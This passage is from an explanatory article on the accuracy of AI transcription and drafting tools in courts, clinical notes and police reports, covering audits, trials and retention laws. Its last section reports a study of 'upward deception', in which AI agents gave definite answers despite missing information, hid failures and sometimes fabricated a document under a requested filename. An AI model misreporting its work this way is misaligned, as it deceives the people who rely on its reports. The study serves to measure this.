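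These reasons support deleting most recordings eventually, but not a 30-day limit for every case. Care proceedings in England and Wales have a 26-week time limit, and many overrun it, so the audio would usually be gone before the judge heard the dispute. A council could keep the recordings that may become evidence and delete the others, or show the family the draft while the audio still exists. JUSTICE wants judges, practitioners, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care processes to settle the standard together, and doesn't propose a fixed period itself. Lefley thinks it is unrealistic to expect the suppliers to change their tools unprompted, and notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases.

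If a council deletes its own audio, the only surviving recording may belong to the parent. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that family justice leaders have seen covert recording grow. The council could then be unable to show that a parent's clip leaves out the rest of the conversation.

### AI transcripts in court

Courts are also starting to use AI for their own records. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* describes a pilot in the Crown Court, where contractors currently produce the transcripts. The courts service wants to know whether the Ministry of Justice's in-house tool can meet the required accuracy in less time and at lower cost. *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Court also let six barristers record a case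 instead of taking notes by hand, and acknowledged that this was a leap into the unknown.

Court reporters have opposed this kind of change for years. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents the profession in the United States, argues that a trained person should make the official record and certify it. A reporter can ask a witness who mumbles to repeat the answer, and the reporter who certifies the record is responsible for every word. The association's members stand to lose work to AI, so its claims about accuracy need independent support. The point about interrupting holds regardless, because software that works from a finished recording can't ask a witness to repeat an answer. The case for human accuracy is weaker, given how many sentences Philadelphia's court reporters got wrong when transcribing African American English.

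A court can correct either kind of transcript if it has the recording and somebody thinks to listen to it, which doesn't always happen. Harrington told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that a police officer may write down what they think they heard on an unclear recording, and the transcript goes into evidence if nobody contests it. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told New Law Journal that the government's research on AI court transcripts should assess their accuracy and fairness, and that the safeguards should include keeping the audio.

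## Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes

A clinical note is far shorter than the conversation it describes. In the 45 rehabilitation sessions used in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the therapists' notes contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. An ambient scribe also has to shorten the consultation, so it can lose or change what a patient said even when the transcript is perfect.

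### How a scribe builds a note

Clinical notes commonly follow the SOAP layout, and many scribes sort the conversation into its four parts. The Subjective part holds what the patient reports, and the Objective part holds what the clinician observes or measures. The Assessment is the clinician's interpretation, and the Plan lists what happens next.

The language model receives the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions from the developer. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the prompts tested in the study. Both told the model to act as a medical office assistant, add nothing that was not in the transcript, and fill in a template with headings such as medications and examination findings. One asked for a note that was both "ultra-concise" and "highly detailed", which left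 the balance to the model.

Putting a remark in the wrong section of the note can change its meaning. If a patient reports a swollen knee and the draft lists "knee swollen" under Objective instead of Subjective, it becomes something a clinician saw, and later readers will usually trust it more.

### An audit of three scribes

The most detailed public count of scribe errors is the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. They ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. No real patients took part. British clinicians saw actors in 57 of the consultations, and another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One product wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, and the audit covered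 565 notes in total.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first searched every note for errors twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared the full note with the full transcript. They were told to reject a suspected error if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements.

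Only 618 findings survived, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total, which is the headline figure. Some findings describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with at least one error was 21% for one product and just over 40% for each of the other two. These rates don't rank the products fairly, because the one with the lowest rate received transcripts while the others worked from audio.

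Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of them. The AI reviewers may have been stricter than a doctor would be, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them.

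The 31.3% rate can't be applied to any particular clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and access might have stopped them from inventing names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied widely with the material, from 13.5% of notes for ten of the consultations the researchers wrote to 43.4% for the British ones.

### What happened to people's words

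One patient recalled that their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was about 7.7%. The AI scribe recorded 7.0% without the "about," and the lower number made the diabetes look better controlled.

Another patient reported inflamed knees, and the clinician examined them and found swelling and redness. The note listed both as "denied", which in medical notes means that the patient said they did not have the symptom, so it reversed the patient's account. An insurer who compared this note with a later claim might conclude that the patient had changed their story.

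Two of the three products added invented examinations to notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, with a description of the rash.

Gaps in the audio produced some of the most dangerous additions. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The AI scribe listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

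The scribes also turned plans into events. They recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it at reception, and turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. One clinician suggested a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". The scribe had kept the false start and dropped the correction, the reverse of what a clean verbatim transcript would have done.

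Fox and colleagues had a category for notes that present plans or possibilities as done or definite, which is their closest category to a lost hedge. The first stage flagged 552 possible errors of this kind, but the reviewers upheld only 4.5%, the lowest rate of any category. The reviewers had instructions to reject justified clinical inferences and clinically immaterial errors, and they could have rejected a missing "I think" on either ground. The audit therefore probably undercounts the errors that matter most to someone whose exact words may later be in dispute.

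### How the review standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the strictness of their review had affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 suspected errors, using the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The strict instruction was to reject a suspected error if rejecting it was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. The lenient one was to uphold a suspected error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

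The model upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the full strict panel had upheld in this sample, and added 889 more. The two instructions therefore acted as higher and lower thresholds for the same judgment.

Changing the reviewer also changed the results, but by less. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 upheld 17.8% of the errors, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus 5, and flagged 54.8% of the notes.

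Neither instruction gives the true error rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. A hospital looking for mistakes that could injure a patient has good reason to use a strict standard, since a list of every arguable phrase would make the dangerous errors harder to find. The lenient standard is arguably better for a record that someone may later have to defend under questioning, since it makes the omission of "most days" harder to dismiss as minor.

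A buyer who asks a supplier for its error rate learns little without seeing the instructions the reviewers followed. NHS England expects organisations to obtain that rate, but Fox and colleagues point out that no agreed standard exists for calculating it. They published their own prompts and verdicts so that others can repeat the count. Finding and reviewing the errors in all 565 notes cost about $530 in model use.

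### Why published rates disagree

Other researchers have used human reviewers, and their results look very different from one another.

For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate AI drafts of their own notes. The physicians had volunteered to try an AI scribe with real patients in the summer of 2024. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Trainee doctors read the scripts aloud with a researcher playing the patient and one of two commercial scribes running. The trainees then looked for errors in the drafts.

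Asgari and colleagues ran 25 mock British consultations through 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, then recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting notes sentence by sentence. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe, according to a 2024 preprint of the study. The company calls the study "our paper" and names GPT-4 as the model tested.

| Study | Who judged the notes | Result | Commercial ties |
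|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | AI models told to reject doubtful errors | An error in 31.3% of 565 notes | Authors build evaluation tools, and tested none of their own products |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physicians who had seen the patients | A problem in 32% of 356 notes, including omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5% | The scribe's supplier provided the figures on editing |
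| Biro and colleagues | Trainee doctors who had read the scripts aloud | An error in 70% of 44 notes | None declared |
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician for disagreements | 1.47% of note sentences invented, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | Most authors worked for a scribe company |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring errors in different units. Asgari and colleagues' invention rate of 1.47% is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with a finding that one note in three contains an error. Their average note had 29 sentences, and their figures work out to roughly two invented sentences for every five notes and nearly four omitted sentences per note. The doctors judged that 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

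The reviewers also had different chances of noticing a mistake. The trainees in the study by Biro and colleagues had just read the conversation aloud. The physicians at Davis typically rated a note from memory about four hours after the visit, and spent a median of 38 seconds on the form. These differences could explain much of the gap between 70% and 32%, although the products and the consultations differed too. Biro and colleagues also edited their scripts for clarity before anyone read them aloud, which may have removed some of the hesitations and doubts that a scribe has to handle in real consultations.

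Omissions cause the most disagreement. They accounted for 83% of the errors from one product that Biro and colleagues tested and 54% from the other, but only 23% of the findings in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Reviewers can easily check whether an invented fact appears in the transcript, but to identify an omission they must judge what the note should have contained, and strict reviewers can nearly always argue that the missing fact wasn't needed. The AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. They also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader would not have looked there.

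Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that either figure is right, because both methods tend to miss omissions. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions are the hardest errors for a clinician to catch, because nothing on the page reminds the clinician of them. AI checkers also miss them.

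An average can also hide large differences between versions of the same tool. Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions in a set of 25 notes from 24 to 10 by rewriting the prompt. When they instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major inventions rose from 4 to 25. A supplier could make a change like this overnight, and the previous month's error rate would no longer describe the product.

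### Errors in everyday use

Most of these studies used scripts and actors, but *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drew on ordinary clinics. It analysed 467 comments that physicians in a large US hospital system left about individual notes, from 50,123 consultations. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions accounted for 18.5% of the comments that might concern safety. Another 9.5% were about statements credited to the wrong person, or confusion over who was in the room. Such errors can put a spouse's remark in the record as the patient's own.

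The comments show that such errors reach physicians in practice, but not how often. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, and one left 151. A busy doctor who spots a wrong dose may correct it without leaving a comment.

It is also unclear how many errors survive the physician's review. In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing figures, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about one note in seven unchanged. Those unedited notes may have been accurate, or the physicians may not have read them closely. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led a similar study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart.

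### Scribes compared with clinicians

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians by having both write notes from the same five recorded consultations (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case.

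According to Federal Practitioner, clinicians' notes on one patient with back pain averaged 43.8 points out of 50, while AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3. The clinicians also did better on all ten qualities that raters scored, including accuracy and freedom from invention and bias. The scribes fell furthest behind on recordings with background noise or a masked speaker.

This is good evidence that the scribes wrote worse notes than attentive clinicians, but weaker evidence that they write worse notes than clinicians do at work, because the clinicians in the study wrote from a recording, outside a real clinic. Notes also score points for qualities such as organisation and brevity, which a charitable paraphrase may have. The scale can be unreliable too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely agreed.

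The researchers had no declared ties to scribe companies, and two disclosed working for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Their contracts did not allow them to interpret the results for specific vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a product.

A scribe company's comparison was more favorable to the software, though physicians still did better. Fox and colleagues report that it found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. Some of the physicians' apparent inventions may have come from the patient's chart.

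### How Ontario chose its scribes

Public buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) examined how the province selected the 20 suppliers whose AI scribes it recommends to doctors. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators assessed the resulting notes.

All 20 approved suppliers of AI scribes submitted notes with errors. Nine of the scribes produced notes with made-up information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

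Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a supplier could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Bidders also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They had to sign a declaration that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recording several times and sent the best result.

Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is right that the auditor's figures do not count harm to patients. However, the province approved the scribes after seeing those results, and the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Two recordings are also too few to estimate how often any of the scribes makes mistakes.

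### Who gains from the errors

None of these researchers sorted errors by who would benefit from them, but the examples from Fox and colleagues allow a rough attempt.

Some errors protect the clinician. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the clinician had advised the patient of those risks. If the patient later suffered a bleed and complained, the false entry would help the clinician's defence. A record of an examination that never happened would similarly help a clinician accused of missing something.

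Other errors hurt the clinician. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient, so the treatment appeared to have no basis. In another case, a clinician warned a patient to seek urgent help for sudden weight gain, but the note recorded only advice to book a routine appointment. That clinician would have trouble proving they gave the warning.

These errors can also help or harm patients. In one note, an AI scribe invented disturbed sleep, which made the patient sound sicker. That might support a compensation claim, but it could also lead to unnecessary treatment. Another note left out the clinician's advice to stay off work, which the patient might need to show an employer.

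The errors seem to come from the AI's tendency to produce a standard note, with an examination, some advice and a definite plan. They don't consistently favour doctors or patients. The clinician's review could still introduce a bias, because a doctor has an obvious reason to restore a missing diagnosis but less reason to delete an invented examination that makes the visit look thorough. Researchers could test this by comparing the drafts with the signed notes.

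### Notes and bills

In the United States, the clinic has a financial interest in the note too. Insurers pay for an office visit according to a code, and the higher codes are for longer visits or more complex decisions. A more detailed note can support a higher code. The higher code may be proper if the doctor did the work and previously failed to write it down, but the note may also exaggerate the visit.

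The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not, between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF reports that adopters billed for 1.81 more relative value units a week, a rise of 5.8%. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses these units to price physicians' work. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, puts the gain at about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so some of the increase came from extra visits. The researchers could not tell whether the higher billing reflected more care or fuller notes.

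Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but this is limited evidence that the notes were accurate. An insurer reviewing a claim normally has the note and not the conversation, so a note that overstated the visit would still support the claim.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for existing ones. The analysis had no comparison group of systems without AI scribes, and the period began well before most doctors used them.

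The billing rules also changed in 2021, and the billing code now depends mainly on the complexity of the decisions or the time spent, and less on the written history and examination. So an invented examination should add less to a bill than it once did, but an overstated diagnosis could add more. If a scribe turned the injured worker's "It doesn't hurt that much, most days" into "persistent pain, poorly controlled", the change could both strengthen the worker's claim and raise the clinic's bill.

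Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require something like a conspiracy across unrelated hospitals, and suggests that doctors may have billed too little before. It adds that anyone who suspects fraud can check the bill against the digital record of the visit, but this is possible only if someone has kept the recording.

Billing can shift even without software that suggests codes. Nabla, which sells an AI scribe, describes an eight-week pilot at University of Toledo Health in which clinicians used the scribe but no coding assistant. The share of existing patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 41% to 45%, and the share billed at level 5, the highest, rose from 3% to 5%. These are marketing figures from a short trial, and Nabla presents the increase as a benefit of better documentation.

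Insurers and hospitals disagree about what such increases mean, and both have money at stake. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an estimate by Blue Health Intelligence, an insurance data company, that more aggressive coding with AI has added about $2.3 billion to US health spending. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and argues that they ignore other causes, such as an ageing population, and hospitals' legal duty to code properly. Gigi Magan, a family doctor quoted by Digital Health Insights, thinks the notes are finally "catching up to what we always did".

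Magan may well be right about many visits. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare recordings, notes and bills from the same visits, with and without a scribe.

### Stigmatising language

A note can also harm a patient through its tone. Writing that the patient "claims" to be in pain encourages the next reader to doubt the pain, much as "Smith claimed" casts doubt on a statement in a police transcript.

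The studies of scribe errors contain little evidence on stigmatising language. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues reported bias in only 4 of the 356 notes (1.1%). The survey question was whether a note included or left out information in a way that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable groups. A physician could easily answer no and still sign a note with "claims" in it, especially if they would have used the word themselves. Fox and colleagues deliberately did not search for stigmatising language, and they warn against reading its absence from their results as a rate of zero.

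Some physicians object to the way scribes refer to patients. Of the comments Dai and colleagues studied that might concern safety, 15.6% were about wording, including wrong pronouns, misspelt names and inappropriate language. The figure combines all of these, so it doesn't show how often the wording was disparaging.

Buyers could ask suppliers to test for bias before signing a contract. Ontario asked bidders to describe their controls against bias but did not require test results. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario has recommended that Supply Ontario require them in future or run its own tests.

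## Police reports and forms that ask for more than was said

Some AI scribes described a physical examination in their notes of a telephone call, perhaps because their template had a heading for one. Police reports and official forms pose the same problem. They have sections for times, causes and sequences of events, but people who have just been in a fight or an accident rarely give all of these in order.

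When a statement lacks information that a report or form requires, the drafter can leave a gap, ask someone or infer the answer. Suppose an accident form has a "Cause" box with the options "faulty equipment", "worker error" and "other", and the injured worker has said only, "I think the ladder slipped. I might have been rushing." Leaving the box blank preserves the doubt, but the office may send the form back. A follow-up question could settle the matter if the worker is still there. Ticking "faulty equipment" is quickest, but later readers won't know that the drafter guessed.

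### From body camera to police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras in the United States, makes Draft One, the country's best-known AI tool for writing police reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and the software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. The shortest option is about 200 words and the longest is 600 to 800.

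The software then analyses the transcript and suggests details the officer might add. The officer can type or speak these, or skip the step. The language model writes the narrative from the transcript and the officer's additions, without using the video.

Draft One can therefore prompt the officer for missing information before it writes the report. It can also insert a bracketed "INSERT" note where the audio lacks something the report needs. The officer can't submit the report while any of these notes remain, but can delete them without filling them in.

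The third option, inference, is harder to control. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the draft typically follows a standard structure that includes the basis for suspicion or probable cause (the legal ground for an arrest). If a model has to fill that section and its input shows that the officer made an arrest, it could easily present an ambiguous remark as grounds for the arrest. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

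Axon's advice to officers can also change what is on the recording. The guide encourages them to say aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. This should help on a noisy street. But if a witness says "I think he pushed me" and the officer repeats "Okay, he pushed you", the clearest version on the recording leaves out "I think".

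Axon does not store the details an officer adds after the incident, although its log shows that the officer provided some. If the draft contains a fact that is not in the recording, a lawyer may therefore be unable to tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it.

Police departments can turn on safeguards against careless review. One inserts obvious errors into the draft and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change a minimum amount of text, though some departments only recommend this. These checks can show that the officer looked at the draft, but the officer could pass both without noticing that it dropped someone's "I think".

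Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection and that they are willing to testify to it, but the draft may already have altered that recollection. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. They say in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, that errors in the report could distort people's memories and that actively reviewing it gave only partial protection. An officer who attended the incident might resist such errors better than someone who had only read about it.

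### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied a British trial of the first version of ADA, an AI tool that drafts statements for witnesses to sign. Officers at Hertfordshire Constabulary interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video, and ADA turned the audio into a witness statement with a standard five-part structure.

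The developers logged several details that ADA had invented. One draft included a statement that the weather was clear and "there were no obstructions to my view", although the witness had mentioned neither. A human officer had added almost the same sentence to one of the statements from around 2001 that Milne and colleagues studied. Another ADA draft put a threat at "around 18:00" when the witness had given no time, and a third gave a woman's height and hair colour, neither of which came from the interview.

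Investigators like a statement to include these details, so a reviewer may not find them suspicious. They could do serious damage in court, where a defence lawyer with the recording can ask the witness why they signed something they never said. Inventions became easier to prevent as the pilot went on, but the officers said omissions were common.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also printed extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one by ADA and one by an officer. In the officer's version, the man put his hands around the witness's neck but "didn't squeeze". ADA wrote that he assaulted her "by attempting to strangle me", which attributes an intention to him. The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of her hand during an emergency call, whereas ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. The evaluation doesn't establish which version matches the recording,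 so the officer may have made some of the mistakes.

ADA's language was also unlike the witnesses' own. In one comparison, 14 AI statements used longer words and were harder to read than 8 human ones. One AI statement included "insidious", which the officer knew the witness had not said. Officers worried that a witness who spoke differently in court would seem less believable, even if the statement had the right meaning.

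The template affected the interviews too. One officer started asking questions in the order of the statement's five parts, which reduced the editing afterwards. Other officers feared that this would make interviews robotic and that victims would disclose less. But several said they could pay more attention to the victim because they were no longer typing notes, and one officer with dyslexia found the tool a great help.

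### Time savings

Police departments mostly buy these tools to save time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some suppliers, including Axon, have claimed savings of 80% to 90%. Axon's figure of 82% came from an officer it quoted in a press release. More recently, Axon has claimed on its website that Draft One halves the time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

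Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then measured the minutes between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. The officers with Draft One were not significantly faster.

In the main analysis, Draft One reports took about 30 minutes less on average, but the margin of error was wide, from roughly 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. When those reports were given less influence, the estimated saving was about 2%, with a range from 20% faster to 20% slower. A modest saving is therefore still possible, but the trial is strong evidence that the 2024 version did not halve the time in Manchester, let alone cut it by 82%.

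One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already use stock text for common offences.

About half the officers who used Draft One nevertheless believed it had saved them time, the trial's lead author, Ian Adams, said on RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). This casts doubt on surveys in which users estimate their own savings. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), for example, developers evaluated their own report-writing system, and officers reported saving about 22 minutes per report, or 42%.

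The Manchester department decided not to buy Draft One. According to Adams, the quote was about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also declined to keep it after a three-month trial. In Hertfordshire, ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes per incident, though the estimate came from a small number of cases and an early version.

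If a department expects reports in half the time, the reports may also be less accurate because officers have too little time to compare the draft with the recording.

### What 92 senior officers noticed

Besides possibly saving time, AI could reduce human errors such as accidental omissions, according to an argument cited in Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). This is plausible because officers leave out a lot when they write from notes.

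A 2026 experiment by Adams and colleagues tested whether AI made reports better. They recruited 92 US officers ranked sergeant or above, with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. The officers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which involved AI. Draft One had drafted 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation.

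The reviewers did no better than a coin flip at telling the two kinds of report apart. They approved about 22% of each kind. Their overall quality ratings did not differ significantly either, but they rated the AI reports lower on accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The accuracy finding is suggestive but not conclusive. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers rated reports on six qualities, which made a chance difference on at least one of them more likely. The AI reports scored lower on all six. If the ratings were independent, all six would favor the same kind of report by chance only about 3% of the time. But they probably weren't independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on several qualities at once.

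The ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed, and fluent or awkward writing could mislead raters about whether a statement was true. To find out which reports were more faithful, researchers would have to check them against the body-camera footage. The reports probably came from the Manchester trial as well, which would make the AI drafts about two years old.

The findings on completeness are more worrying for anyone relying on supervisors as a safeguard, because reviewers rated the AI reports as less complete but approved them just as often. Adams and colleagues point out that a tool working only from a transcript will leave out what the officer saw. On the podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, gave the example of a person who sweats and looks around while answering. Those observations may explain why an officer doubted the answer, so the report needs them even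 if every spoken word in it is correct.

Software analysis found that the AI reports used more complex language and were harder to read. Adams suggests that the officer instead write an outline or dictate rough notes first, have the AI turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. This would record the officer's own recollection before they see the AI's version, and someone could later compare the two.

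### First drafts that disappeared

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft. The officer edited the text and copied it into the department's own system. The original disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could tell afterwards which sentences the AI had written.

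Suppose a report says a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Without the first draft, a court can't tell whether the officer added this from memory or the model inferred it from the audio. An officer who lied could blame the software, and one who made an honest mistake in reviewing the draft could be accused of lying.

An Axon product manager had explained the decision at a public discussion. "The last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches", the manager said, referring to the material that police and prosecutors may have to give the defence. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to keep every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the software and the officer.

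EFF has the better argument about the first draft. An officer's successive rewrites may reveal little, but the first draft is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed. Keeping it would also let a department count the errors its officers catch.

Some departments could not list the reports that involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that their Draft One reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for that wording, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

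Axon has since changed the product, and its 2026 user guides list an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing features. The company also plans to use pairs of AI drafts and final reports to teach Draft One each department's preferred style. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says the system will keep only edits that recur in more than 60% of a department's pairs, and only rules about style and formatting. This could save officers some repetitive corrections. But if most officers in a department delete "I think" as padding, the software might learn the deletion as a style rule and begin leaving the phrase out.

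### Prosecutors and state laws

The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, does not accept police narratives written with AI. In a memo, the office said it does not fear new technology and hopes such reports will become reliable, but has "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now". Other prosecutors have been less strict. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports, and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

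Refusing AI-drafted reports protects cases from AI errors only if officers comply, and prosecutors can't reliably detect violations if experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI draft. A disclosure rule has the same weakness, although an officer who signs a false declaration takes a greater personal risk.

Utah and California were the first states to pass laws on AI-drafted police reports, both in 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure and adds record-keeping rules. A law firm's guide, *SB 524*, explains that a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any audio or video that went into the report. California's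 law does not treat an AI draft as the officer's statement unless it becomes the signed report, which is also relevant to the hearsay rules.

Police groups opposed the bill. Brian Marvel, president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, told KVPR (2025) that the original version would have heavily burdened short-staffed forces by making them keep every draft. He considered the final law an improvement. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, who supported the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

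Keeping only the first AI draft seems a sensible compromise, because comparing it with the final report shows what the officer changed. Finding what the model changed requires the recording, so an audit trail that identifies the recording is useful for this only while the recording exists. It is unclear how the law applies to details that an officer dictates to Draft One after the incident, since Axon doesn't store them.

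Adams would go further and let police agencies and the public see the hidden instructions that suppliers give their models. Suppliers regard these as trade secrets. For example, an instruction to "write confidently" could remove hedges from thousands of reports without the officers or defendants knowing why.

### Forms with required answers

A form leaves even less room for doubt than a report, because many of its questions accept only a date, a number or a tick. Axon already advertises Form One, a product that fills in common police forms from body-camera transcripts and dictation.

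AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could make guessing more common as their use grows. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not properly complete. In one type of task, the agent had to answer a question from a file that turned out to be incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant. An honest agent would report that the file didn't contain the answer.

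Most agents gave a definite answer anyway. When the researchers disabled the tool for reading the file, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, while Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5%. The rates were higher when the agent could open the file but did not find the information it needed. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name.

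Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition applies whenever an agent's final report makes the task look successful but the log of its actions shows that it failed, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An agent that said it was guessing counted as honest.

In the same study, agents concealed failures more often when they had to answer in a strict format, such as multiple choice, and adding instructions to the prompt reduced the problem only slightly. A required field on a form is a strict format, so telling a model "do not guess" may not be enough if the software accepts only "yes" or "no".

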